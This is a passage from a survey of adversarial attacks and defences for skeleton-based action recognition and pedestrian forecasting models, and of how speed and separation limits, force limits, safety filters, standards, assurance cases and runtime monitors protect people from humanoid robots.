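In adversarial training, developers alter recordings to fool the model as it learns, then train it on those recordings with the correct labels. This takes a lot of computing, and a model trained on one attack may still fail against another. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the SMART attack still succeeded almost every time against models trained with TRADES, a version of adversarial training developed for images. TRADES also lowered accuracy on NTU by three to five percentage points.

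The defence method BEAT trains on many altered movements instead of relying on one attack. These movements stay close to the original in bone length, position, velocity and acceleration. BEAT adds five small networks that adjust the existing recogniser's scores, then averages the results. The recogniser itself stays unchanged, so a developer can protect it without retraining it.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with BEAT | SMART's success | SMART's success with BEAT |
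|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 76.8% | 76.5% | 100% | 63% |
| CTR-GCN | 82.9% | 82.8% | 100% | 73% |
| SGN | 86.2% | 86.1% | 100% | 40% |
| MS-G3D | 89.4% | 88.8% | 100% | 32% |

BEAT barely reduces accuracy. It lowered the success rate of CIASA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, from at least 97 per cent of recordings to between 34 and 71 per cent. Averaging seems to provide much of the protection, because with only one added network, the SMART attack still succeeded against SGN 96 per cent of the time.

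But averaging could also make gradient-based attacks fail without removing the model's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that the average gradient approached zero as they added networks, which leaves such attacks little to follow even if a small perturbation would succeed. To test for this, they built an adaptive attack that averages gradients over several randomly shifted versions of the movement. It raised SMART's success rate by at most 3.5 percentage points, which they took as evidence that BEAT's protection was real.

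### An attack that goes around BEAT

Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. *TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to transfer from a substitute network to the target. According to the paper, earlier skeleton attacks transfer poorly because a recogniser's loss changes very sharply with small changes to the model, so a perturbation tuned to one network may do nothing to another. The attack adds small networks with slightly varied parameters to the substitute and looks for a perturbation that works on all of them. It also accounts for how a change in one frame affects the next.

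The table gives TASAR's success rate on NTU when each coordinate could change by at most 0.01:

| Substitute network | Target network | No defence | BEAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | ST-GCN | 99% | 98% | 13% |
| ST-GCN | MS-G3D | 65% | 52% | 10% |
| ST-GCN | CTR-GCN | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| MS-G3D | ST-GCN | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| MS-G3D | MS-G3D | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| MS-G3D | CTR-GCN | 41% | 32% | 18% |

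BEAT barely helped, and it gave almost no protection when the substitute and the target had the same design. This makes sense because BEAT leaves the original recogniser in place, so a perturbation that fools the recogniser will often fool the protected version too. If a robot maker put BEAT on a publicly available recogniser, attackers could use the public version as an excellent substitute.

The results for SMART cast even more doubt on BEAT. Perturbations that SMART computed on an ordinary MS-G3D fooled the BEAT version 80 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues ran SMART directly on the BEAT version, with five times as many steps, it succeeded only 32 per cent of the time. An attacker who can see the whole defended model should do at least as well as one who ignores the defence. The two tests used different settings, but a gap this large suggests that BEAT was partly hiding useful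 gradients and that its original results overstated the protection.

TRADES did better here because it retrains the whole network, so an ordinary network is a poor substitute for it. It could help against attackers who lack the robot's parameters, although it failed against SMART when the attacker had them. Attackers without the parameters also struggle to control which wrong label the network gives. Even when the other network was undefended, TASAR attacks transferred to it produced the chosen label less than 11 per cent of the time.

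Diao and colleagues, who designed the label-only attack BASAR, propose another kind of adversarial training, which mixes ordinary recordings with altered movements, some within the body's limits and some beyond them. They report that the right mixture improves both accuracy and robustness. If so, developers could avoid the loss of accuracy that TRADES causes.

### Training a forecasting model

Saadatnejad and colleagues used adversarial training on D-Pool, a model that forecasts pedestrians' paths. They continued training the model on a mixture of original paths and paths that S-ATTack had altered by up to 3 centimetres at each point.

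| Extra training | Average forecast error | Forecast collisions, no attack | Forecast collisions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 m | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Random noise | 0.57 m | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| S-ATTack examples | 0.60 m | 6.5% | 14.7% |

Training on random noise hardly helped, so the model needed examples of the specific changes that mislead it. Training on those examples increased forecast error by 3 centimetres. That seems a good trade for a robot that moves around a lobby.

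But the test allowed much smaller changes than the 20 centimetres in the team's main experiments. One example in which the hardened model withstood a large change is not enough to show that the protection extends to 20 centimetres.

A model that forecasts fewer collisions isn't always safer. It could score well on this test by learning that people nearly always avoid one another. That would make it harder to trick into a false alarm, but it might miss someone who was about to walk into the robot. The small increase in average error doesn't rule this out, because real collisions are rare in the recordings.

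For cars, Schumann and colleagues argue that tests which alter only the observed path can make a forecasting model look more robust than it is, because such tests leave out dangerous movements after the forecast. The tests of the hardened D-Pool altered only the observed path.

### Rounding the coordinates

*QCLR*, by Chen, He and colleagues (2026), describes a defence for recognisers that learn mainly from unlabelled recordings. The defence first rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1. Deeper in the network, it rounds again by replacing many of the computed features with the closest match from a short learned list.

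Rounding coordinates to one decimal place can remove a change of 0.01, since 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4. But the same change can move a coordinate from 0.445, which rounds to 0.4, to 0.455, which rounds to 0.5. If coordinates are spread evenly, an attacker who can change each one by up to 0.01 could push about one in five across a rounding boundary, and rounding would turn each of those changes into a jump of 0.1.

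Rounding also blocks ordinary gradient attacks because most tiny changes don't affect the rounded value, which makes the gradient zero. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted the attacks to ignore the rounding when they compute gradients. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), SMART, and APGD-DLR, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size and is designed to cope with misleading gradients. Without QCLR, all three succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on NTU. With it, they did much worse:

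| Recogniser | Accuracy before QCLR | Accuracy with QCLR | PGD | SMART | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkeletonCLR | 68.3% | 71.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 54.9% |
| AimCLR | 74.3% | 73.8% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 58.9% |
| ActCLR | 80.9% | 77.5% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 41.4% |

The last column is the most reliable. PGD could change each coordinate by up to 0.01, and APGD-DLR by only 0.005, so every perturbation that APGD-DLR found was also within PGD's budget. PGD missed most of them. At a budget of 0.01, the true vulnerability of the protected ActCLR is therefore at least 41 per cent. PGD's figure is only 1.3 per cent because the attack works poorly against rounding.

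Chen and colleagues argue that QCLR's rounding absorbs perturbations and doesn't merely hide the gradient. When they tested its two parts separately, the results suggested that this is true of rounding the input but not of rounding the internal features. Rounding only the input cut APGD-DLR's success to between 41 and 60 per cent. When they rounded only the internal features, PGD succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time, but APGD-DLR still succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

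BASAR, an attack that doesn't use gradients, gives further evidence of some real protection. It always succeeded, but against the protected ActCLR it had to move joints more than three times as far, and the average change in bone length rose from 11 to 20 per cent. That should make the altered skeleton much easier to spot.

QCLR triples the computing time, though Chen and colleagues still processed 433 recordings per second. On a robot, the coarse coordinates might be a bigger problem than the slowdown. If they are in metres, rounding to the nearest 0.1 makes a hand appear to move in jumps of 10 centimetres. A recogniser can evidently work with that, but a planner that keeps the robot's arm 15 centimetres from someone's hand could not. Finer rounding keeps more detail but protects less. With steps of 0.01, APGD-DLR succeeded against ActCLR 93 per cent of the time.

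The team also tried BEAT on these three recognisers. On NTU, PGD succeeded against it at least 93 per cent of the time and APGD-DLR at least 97 per cent. BEAT was designed for recognisers trained on labelled recordings, so the test isn't quite fair, but the results fit the doubts that TASAR raised. Diao and Wang worked on BEAT, TASAR and QCLR, so the same small group of researchers produced much of the evidence for and against these defences.

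### Checking or cleaning the skeleton

A robot could also reject suspicious data before the model uses it. The handshake attack by Koren and colleagues, which can stretch bones, would be a good target for a bone-length check. Suppose the depth scale covers 4.5 metres and the budget is 0.225, which lets each joint move 13 centimetres. If the elbow moves 13 centimetres towards the camera and the wrist 13 centimetres away from it, a 25-centimetre forearm held across the camera's view becomes:

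$$\sqrt{25^2 + 26^2} \approx 36 \text{ cm}$$

That is 44 per cent too long. A check loose enough to allow for ordinary tracking errors could still catch a distortion this large, but not attacks designed to respect anatomy, such as BASAR. Koren and colleagues didn't test whether their attack works when it must preserve bone lengths, so a bone-length check might stop it or might only force the attacker to add another penalty.

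Speed checks can catch a joint that jumps across the room, but not an attack that keeps joint speeds close to the original. A limit strict enough to catch subtle attacks may also make the robot ignore a person who is fighting or falling, because real punches and falls are fast.

Comparing sensors is more promising against some attacks. If someone edits the skeleton data, the robot could recompute the pose from the original camera images, received over a separate connection, and compare the two. If printed clothing hides a visitor from the camera, radar might still detect them. But comparing sensors won't reveal that a person is performing a misleading movement, because every sensor will correctly record the same movement. Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking, for example when a table hides someone's legs from the camera. The robot needs a safe way to respond to uncertainty, or an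 attacker could disable it just by causing disagreements.

Purification is meant to repair an altered recording by adding noise, then using a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. *VideoPure* (2025), which Chang and colleagues cite, applies this to video recognition, but there appears to be no published version for skeleton data. Such a version might work well against an attack that makes movement jittery. It would probably be less effective against the attack by Chang and colleagues, which already uses a diffusion model to make the altered movement look natural, so the purifier would change little.

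### Defending a model that computes reactions

The noise defence, BEAT and QCLR were all tested on recognisers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. None of the defence experiments above used reaction prediction, the task in which Koren and colleagues made a model answer a handshake with a punch. The certified radius depends on how often noisy copies receive the same label, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that outputs coordinates.

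Averaging is harder to use safely for the same reason. If 30 noisy copies of a movement get the label "handshaking" and 20 get "punching", a recogniser can choose the majority label. If a reaction model computes a handshake for 30 copies and a punch for 20, averaging the coordinates gives an arm movement between the two, which could still hit the visitor. A developer could choose the most typical of the 50 reactions, but would then need a new way to prove that a small perturbation can't change the choice.

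Adversarial training should be easier to adapt, since D-Pool also outputs coordinates. Developers could attack a reaction model during training and teach it to keep giving the original reaction. However, adversarial training improved D-Pool against changes of 3 centimetres, while the handshake attack succeeded almost every time only when allowed changes of roughly 13 centimetres or more. Changes that large may make some movements look like a different action, and teaching the model to ignore the difference could make it worse at responding to people.

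## Whether safeguards and assurance can cover what the models cannot

Without a tested defence for models that compute reactions, a robot that offers its hand to strangers needs protection that still works when the model is wrong. Functional-safety engineers would limit distance, speed and force. But the robot has to measure these, and some designs do so with the same cameras and pose estimators that the intent model uses.

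### Keeping people at a distance

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, slows or stops the robot before anyone can reach it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give its formula for the distance at which the robot must react:

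$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If both move at constant speed until the robot brakes, the formula becomes simpler, as in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*:

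$$S_p = (v_r + v_h)\,t_{react} + \left(\frac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right) t_{stop} + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_h$ are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other. If a system can't measure the person's speed, the specification sets $v_h$ at 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre.

Suppose a robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop. Bricher and Müller put the depth error of their pose estimator at about 21 centimetres and the robot's own position error at about 1 centimetre. They leave out $C$ for their depth camera. The distance is then:

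$$(1.0 + 1.6) \times 0.3 + (0.5 + 1.6) \times 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 1.63 \text{ metres}$$

Slowing the robot's hand to a tenth of that speed reduces the distance only to about 1.2 metres, because most of the distance allows for the person's movement. People stand closer than that to shake hands, so a robot that stopped whenever someone came that close could never shake hands.

This calculation uses no gesture or forecast, but the robot still has to detect the person. Factories often use laser scanners, which can't distinguish a person from any other moving object. This makes them hard to evade with clothing, since a pattern that hides its wearer from a person detector doesn't stop the wearer's body from reflecting a laser.

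Bricher and Müller tried replacing the scanner with a depth camera and neural networks, so that the robot could slow down less often. Their robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it:

| Safeguard | Time for the task |
|---|---|
| Arm always moves slowly | 35.1 s |
| Laser scanner | 27.0 s |
| Depth camera with pose estimation | 22.8 s |

The camera saved about four seconds compared with the scanner, but it made the safeguard depend on learned perception. Pose estimation often misplaced arms, and another network in the study failed to detect people at all in some poses. Bricher and Müller describe the work as a feasibility study with one participant and one task, not a certified safety system.

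Measuring a person's speed creates another weakness. In the example, an attacker who made a fast approach look like one of 0.2 metres per second could cut the required distance from 1.63 metres to 0.79. The assumed speeds avoid this problem, but they don't cover every approach. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on approach speeds, excludes running, jumping and falling (ISO, 2010). For a child running at 3 metres per second, the robot in the example would need about 2.5 metres.

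### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but restricts how hard. The limits depend on the region of the body and the type of contact. In the definitions Certifico reproduces, quasi-static contact can clamp a body part between the robot and something else, while transient contact leaves the person free to recoil.

Bricher and Müller used the stricter limits, which apply to clamping. They drove their arm against a measuring device at five speeds, ten times each, and worked out how fast the arm could move without exceeding the limit for each body region. For that task, the maximum was 100 millimetres per second near a hand and 50 near the head. These figures apply to one arm with one screwdriving tool, so a softer robot hand might allow more speed.

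At 100 millimetres per second, a robot would take four seconds to extend its hand by 40 centimetres. Visitors would find that awkward, but a punch at the same speed would be a slow push. The clamping limits probably also apply to handshakes, because the robot's fingers close around the visitor's hand.

A developer who applies the lowest speed limit everywhere needs no information about the person. Bricher and Müller's arm instead set its speed by the nearest body part. If such a robot mistook a child's head for an adult's hand, its permitted speed would double. Their arm also moved at up to 1.6 metres per second when nobody seemed to be close, so the camera had to detect an approaching person in time for the arm to slow down.

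Lifting is harder to protect in this way. To support half the weight of a 70-kilogram resident, a care robot has to push upwards with about 340 newtons throughout the lift. A force sensor can measure that push, but it can't determine on its own whether it is supporting her back or bruising her ribs.

### When stopping is dangerous

Both methods depend on a stopped robot being safe. That is usually a reasonable assumption for an arm bolted to the floor, as long as it isn't trapping anyone, but a bad one for a robot that has lifted someone halfway out of a bath.

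A humanoid also needs power to stay upright. If one 1.3 metres tall lost power and toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at:

$$\sqrt{3gh} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.3} \approx 6.2 \text{ metres per second}$$

That is about 60 times the speed Bricher and Müller allowed near a hand. If the legs folded, the robot would fall more slowly. But the distance formula is meant to stop the robot just before a person reaches it, which leaves no room for the robot to fall over afterwards.

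Keeping the power on doesn't fully solve the problem. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an emergency stop or a move to a fixed recovery posture can itself make a humanoid fall or hit something. The robot has to stop in a way that suits its posture and surroundings at that moment.

### Correcting each command

A safety filter lets the robot keep moving while it avoids a collision. It sits between the controller and the motors, and changes a command only when that command would break a safety condition. A simple filter might limit the speed at which an arm approaches someone's hand:

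$$\text{approach speed} \le \lambda\,(d - d_{min})$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the hand and $d_{min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. With $d_{min}$ at 10 centimetres and λ at 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second when the hand is 30 centimetres away, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 15 centimetres away. At 10 centimetres it must stop. Engineers call this kind of condition a control barrier function.

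The filter depends on an accurate value of $d$. If the pose estimator places the hand 21 centimetres too far away, the arm can keep 10 centimetres from the estimated position and still hit the real hand. An attacker who alters the skeleton data could cause the same error.

Momentum causes a different problem, even when every measurement is correct. Many filters therefore include speed in the quantity they control, known as the safety index. For an arm approaching at speed $v$, it can take this form:

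$$\phi = d_{min} - d + kv$$

A positive index means the arm is too close or is approaching too fast for the remaining distance. The Safe Set Algorithm, one of the filters that Bao and colleagues studied, then requires the index to fall at a rate of at least η, the escape rate. Among the commands that achieve this, it chooses the one closest to the controller's original command.

Suppose a visitor's hand comes into view 30 centimetres from an arm that is moving towards it at 1 metre per second. With $k$ at 0.5 seconds and $d_{min}$ at 10 centimetres, the index is 0.3, so the filter intervenes. To meet the condition, the arm must slow down at a rate of at least $(v + \eta)/k$. If the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies this, and the hand stays still, the result depends on η:

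| Escape rate η | Initial braking needed | Distance covered before stopping | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 2.4 m/s² | 32 cm | Arm hits the hand |
| 0.4 m/s | 2.8 m/s² | 25 cm | Arm stops 5 cm away |
| 0.6 m/s | 3.2 m/s² | 21 cm | Arm stops 9 cm away, if it can brake that hard |

In the first row, the index falls as fast as the filter requires until the moment of contact, so the condition holds but the arm still runs out of space. In the last row, if the arm could brake at only 3 metres per second squared in that posture, no command would meet the condition. Only escape rates between about 0.25 and 0.5 would then work, and that range would change with the arm's speed and posture.

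### How an ordinary request can defeat a filter

Bao and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit both kinds of failure by asking for an extra task, as any user might, without hacking the robot or deceiving its sensors. In their example, a hospital robot is delivering medication when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The extra task is safe, but it leaves the robot in a posture or movement from which the filter fails when the original task resumes.

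The researchers built a program called SIREN that searches for such tasks in simulation. It needs to know the filter's settings, the positions of obstacles and the robot's original task. They tested seven filters, including the Safe Set Algorithm and control barrier functions, and found a successful attack on every one.

Some of the filters relax their conditions when no command can satisfy them all. These filters always return a command, but it may be unsafe, and the attacks worked on them too.

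In one case, the escape rate was again safe only within a narrow range. The arm was moving too fast for the initial rate and hit an obstacle. Raising the rate prevented the collision, but raising it further brought the failure back, because the part of the arm nearest the obstacle had switched from the wrist to the elbow and the robot could no longer produce the required correction.

The team then tried one attack on each filter with a real Unitree G1 humanoid and reports that the failures also occurred there. In the case they describe in detail, the robot completed its original task safely, but its arm hit an obstacle when the researchers added the extra task.

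This is strong evidence that the filters can fail, but weak evidence about how often they would. The researchers chose both the obstacle's position and the extra task when searching for the attacks they later tried on the real robot. A real attacker would usually have to work with the furniture already in the room. The robot tests also used only stationary obstacles and upper-body movement.

A larger comparison used simulated scenarios that the team had already found to be vulnerable. SIREN found 3,277 successful attacks and random search found 1,760. That is 1.86 times as many, although the paper's abstract claims three times as many. Random search succeeded in 35 per cent of its attempts, so an ordinary user in a vulnerable room could plausibly cause a failure by accident. Bao and colleagues also count deadlocks as failures, so some of these failures may have left the robot stuck.

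Socially aware robots might give an attacker another way to add a task. If a visitor holds out a hand and the robot reaches for it, the visitor has given the robot's arm a new destination. A harmless gesture in the right place might therefore work like the request for water, even if the robot interprets it correctly. Bao and colleagues did not test gestures or robots that had to locate obstacles with their own sensors.

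One practical remedy is to stop users from inserting new requests into tasks the robot has already scheduled. This would be a minor inconvenience for users of a delivery robot. But a care robot that applied the same rule to gestures would ignore a resident who reached out for support while it was carrying a tray.

They also suggest adjusting the filter's settings as the task or surroundings change, and adding a monitor that stops the robot after a collision without making it fall. A full solution would need a filter that predicts and avoids situations where no safe command will be available. Bao and colleagues consider this an open research problem.

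### What standards and law cover

Standards for humanoids in public places are less developed than those for factory robots. Part 1 of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. ISO (2025) published the current version of Part 2 in February 2025. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of Part 1 includes the rules on shared workspaces that used to be in ISO/TS 15066 and adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect the robot's safety.

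Cybersecurity rules could help against someone who edits skeleton data, but not against printed clothing or a misleading movement. The changes listed by The Robot Report don't include a test against manipulated sensing.

ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, fits a reception or care robot better than the standards for industrial robots do, but BSI, the British standards body, notes that it doesn't address industrial settings. BSI also explains that the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks leave out the hazards of machines that have to balance. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 to fill that gap.

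By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft of the new standard under review. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The standard will cover only industrial environments, so it won't settle how a humanoid should behave towards visitors in a reception area.

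Another draft, ISO 25874, is broader but at an earlier stage (working draft). ISO describes it as a set of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, including service robots for people of any age or ability.

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing rules overlook dynamic stability, emotional influence and contact with untrained users. All three would matter at a reception desk, where visitors have no training in how to shake hands with a robot.

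As adopted in 2023, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 2027 and requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. It also requires an independent assessment of safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the new humanoid standard, ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), lists the regulation as related legislation.

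The rule on corruption clearly fits an attack that edits a robot's data, but it fits a misleading movement less well because the camera records the movement accurately. The assessment rule might apply to a learned system that slows an arm when people approach, like the one Bricher and Müller tested. A maker could argue that the rule doesn't apply to an intent model that only chooses between greetings, provided something else keeps visitors safe.

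### An assurance case for a handshake

Standards set requirements for a whole class of machines, whereas an assurance case is an argument about one system in one stated use, with evidence for each step. For example, the system might be a humanoid that greets visitors in an office lobby and shakes hands with those who offer.

The hazard is that the robot injures a visitor because it misreads a movement. To cover attacks as well as accidents, the case should assume that the intent model can produce the worst possible output at the worst possible moment. Its main claim is that the robot will still be very unlikely to injure anyone. Several smaller claims could support this:

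| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has no built-in movement for striking people | A list of every movement the controller can run, with punches and kicks deleted | A model that computes joint positions can still produce a punch |
| The arm can't hit or squeeze hard enough to injure | Force measurements for hands, chests and children's heads, and speed and force limits that the robot's software can't change | The robot could still fall on someone |
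| A monitor detects dangerous behaviour in time | Tests with false skeletons, blocked cameras and failed sensors | The monitor may share faulty data with the intent model |
| The fallback response is safe | Trials in which people pull away, push or lean on the robot | The right response may depend on what the person is doing |
| An attacker can't defeat the other protections | Attacks designed for this robot and carried out in front of its sensors | Researchers have no agreed test |

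The functional-safety argument depends mostly on the second claim. If the arm is always slow and gentle, a misread handshake leads to an awkward encounter instead of an injury. The limit on speed and force must hold even when someone takes over the robot's main computer, so it should be in the motors or in a separate controller. The developer also has to test the robot's balance. If these conditions are met, the argument is convincing for a slow handshake, and the published attacks on intent models add little to the risk of injury from a blow.

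The argument is weaker for a robot that lifts people. The developer could add padding and limit how fast the force rises, but the robot would still need to detect where its hands were and whether the resident was ready, so the safety case would depend on the model and its monitor.

Limits on movement don't help when a robot misses a fall, so the evidence would have to come from testing whether the robot detects falls, including when the resident is lying behind furniture or someone has tampered with the sensor. A care home could also give residents an alarm button, so that the robot isn't the only way to get help.

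### Monitoring the robot and falling back safely

A runtime monitor checks the robot while it works and starts a fallback response when something seems wrong. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides such safeguards into those that hand control to a person and those that let the robot avoid the danger itself.

Sinha and colleagues warn that handing control to human operators, though it seems cautious, can overwhelm them and introduce delays. Suppose one operator supervises 30 reception robots, each of which shakes hands 1,000 times a day. If the monitors refer 2 per cent of handshakes to the operator, that makes 600 requests, or one a minute over a ten-hour day, and each visitor has to wait for the operator to respond.

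Some checks don't need an operator or a camera. A sensor in the robot's palm could confirm that a hand is present when the skeleton data shows one. If the sensor detects nothing, the robot could treat the data as suspect and withdraw. The arm would already have moved by then, so this check can supplement a speed limit but can't replace it.

Gong and colleagues find the same timing problem in research on robots that use foundation models. Existing safeguards usually step in only after faulty sensing or reasoning has shaped the robot's decisions. Many also depend on the monitor itself being trustworthy, although a real robot may combine software and remote services from several suppliers.

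Blocking a dangerous movement also leaves its cause in place. If someone has planted a fault in a model's training data, a monitor may stop the resulting punch, but the same trigger will work again. The assurance case should therefore require staff to take the robot out of service after a serious block until they have found the cause.

Sinha and colleagues suggest building some protection into the sensors. Hardware could mark each reading as authentic, so that later stages could detect a false one. This would make it harder to replace camera images before they reach the pose estimator. The robot would also have to authenticate the pose estimator's skeleton data, since most published attacks alter that. Authentication wouldn't detect a misleading movement or a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern.

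Li and colleagues describe the fragility of systems that combine several kinds of sensor data as an overlooked problem in robot safety. If the software that combines the data is a learned model, an attacker may be able to mislead it through one sensor. A simple rule, such as withdrawing whenever the palm sensor and the camera disagree, is easier to test than a learned model.

The fallback needs to be designed as carefully as the monitor. During a handshake, a sensible fallback might be to keep balancing, open the fingers and lower the arm slowly. But a frail visitor may be holding the robot's hand for support, and would fall if it suddenly let go. If the robot held on, it could hurt someone trying to pull free.

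The robot could use force measurements to decide whether to yield or resist. It could yield when someone pulls their hand back and resist when someone leans on the robot. This relies on the direction of the force instead of a guess based on camera images, although it still involves a little interpretation of the person's behaviour. The developer would need to test it with people who pull and lean at the same time.

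### Tests that are still missing

Sinha and colleagues argue that a safety case for a general-purpose robot must rely heavily on testing, but that real-world safety tests are dangerous, slow and expensive. Developers will therefore need to combine many simulated tests with fewer real ones.

A simple calculation shows why real trials aren't enough. If a robot completes $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. A robot that shakes hands 1,000 times a day does so 365,000 times a year. To show that it would cause fewer than one injury a year, the developer would need:

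$$n = 3 \times 365{,}000 \approx 1.1 \text{ million}$$

Testing a robot on a million handshakes would take about three years at 1,000 a day, and would establish its failure rate only for people like those in the trials. Attackers choose unusual movements on purpose, so even that many ordinary handshakes would give little evidence about how the robot responds to an attack.

Simulations can cover more cases if they reproduce the relevant faults. For a handshake, the simulation would need to show what happens when a visitor fills the camera's view and the pose estimator loses track of an arm. It would also need to accurately model the visitor's response, since the visitor might flinch, laugh or grip harder. Sinha and colleagues say researchers still need to close the gap between simulated and real results, and to combine the two kinds of evidence in a statistically sound way.

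Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to break a system, is standard for AI systems in general but still new in robotics, according to Sinha and colleagues. When the tests cover attacks that make a robot misread human intent, the testers should include people who know the robot's safeguards and can design attacks that evade them. They should test the robot in person, using clothes, movements and ordinary requests, as well as with edited data.

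Gong and colleagues find that the field lacks shared benchmarks and standard measures. Researchers usually test attacks and defences on their own tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. Few studies report how much a defence reduces ordinary performance. A robot could avoid misreading handshakes by refusing all of them, so a useful test must also measure how often it responds properly to people who mean no harm.

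Tests also need to separate trivial errors from dangerous ones. Sinha and colleagues call for measures that take severity into account. In the experiments by Koren and colleagues, a forced handshake and a forced punch each counted as one successful attack. An assurance case needs to record how many errors ended in contact, which part of the body the robot touched and how hard, and whether anyone fell or was frightened.

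Sinha and colleagues want evaluation to continue after the robot enters service. A new intent model could change how the robot responds to a gesture, and a new sofa in the lobby could create a situation in which its safety filter is vulnerable. After either change, the developer would have to check which parts of the assurance case still held before the robot interacted with people again.
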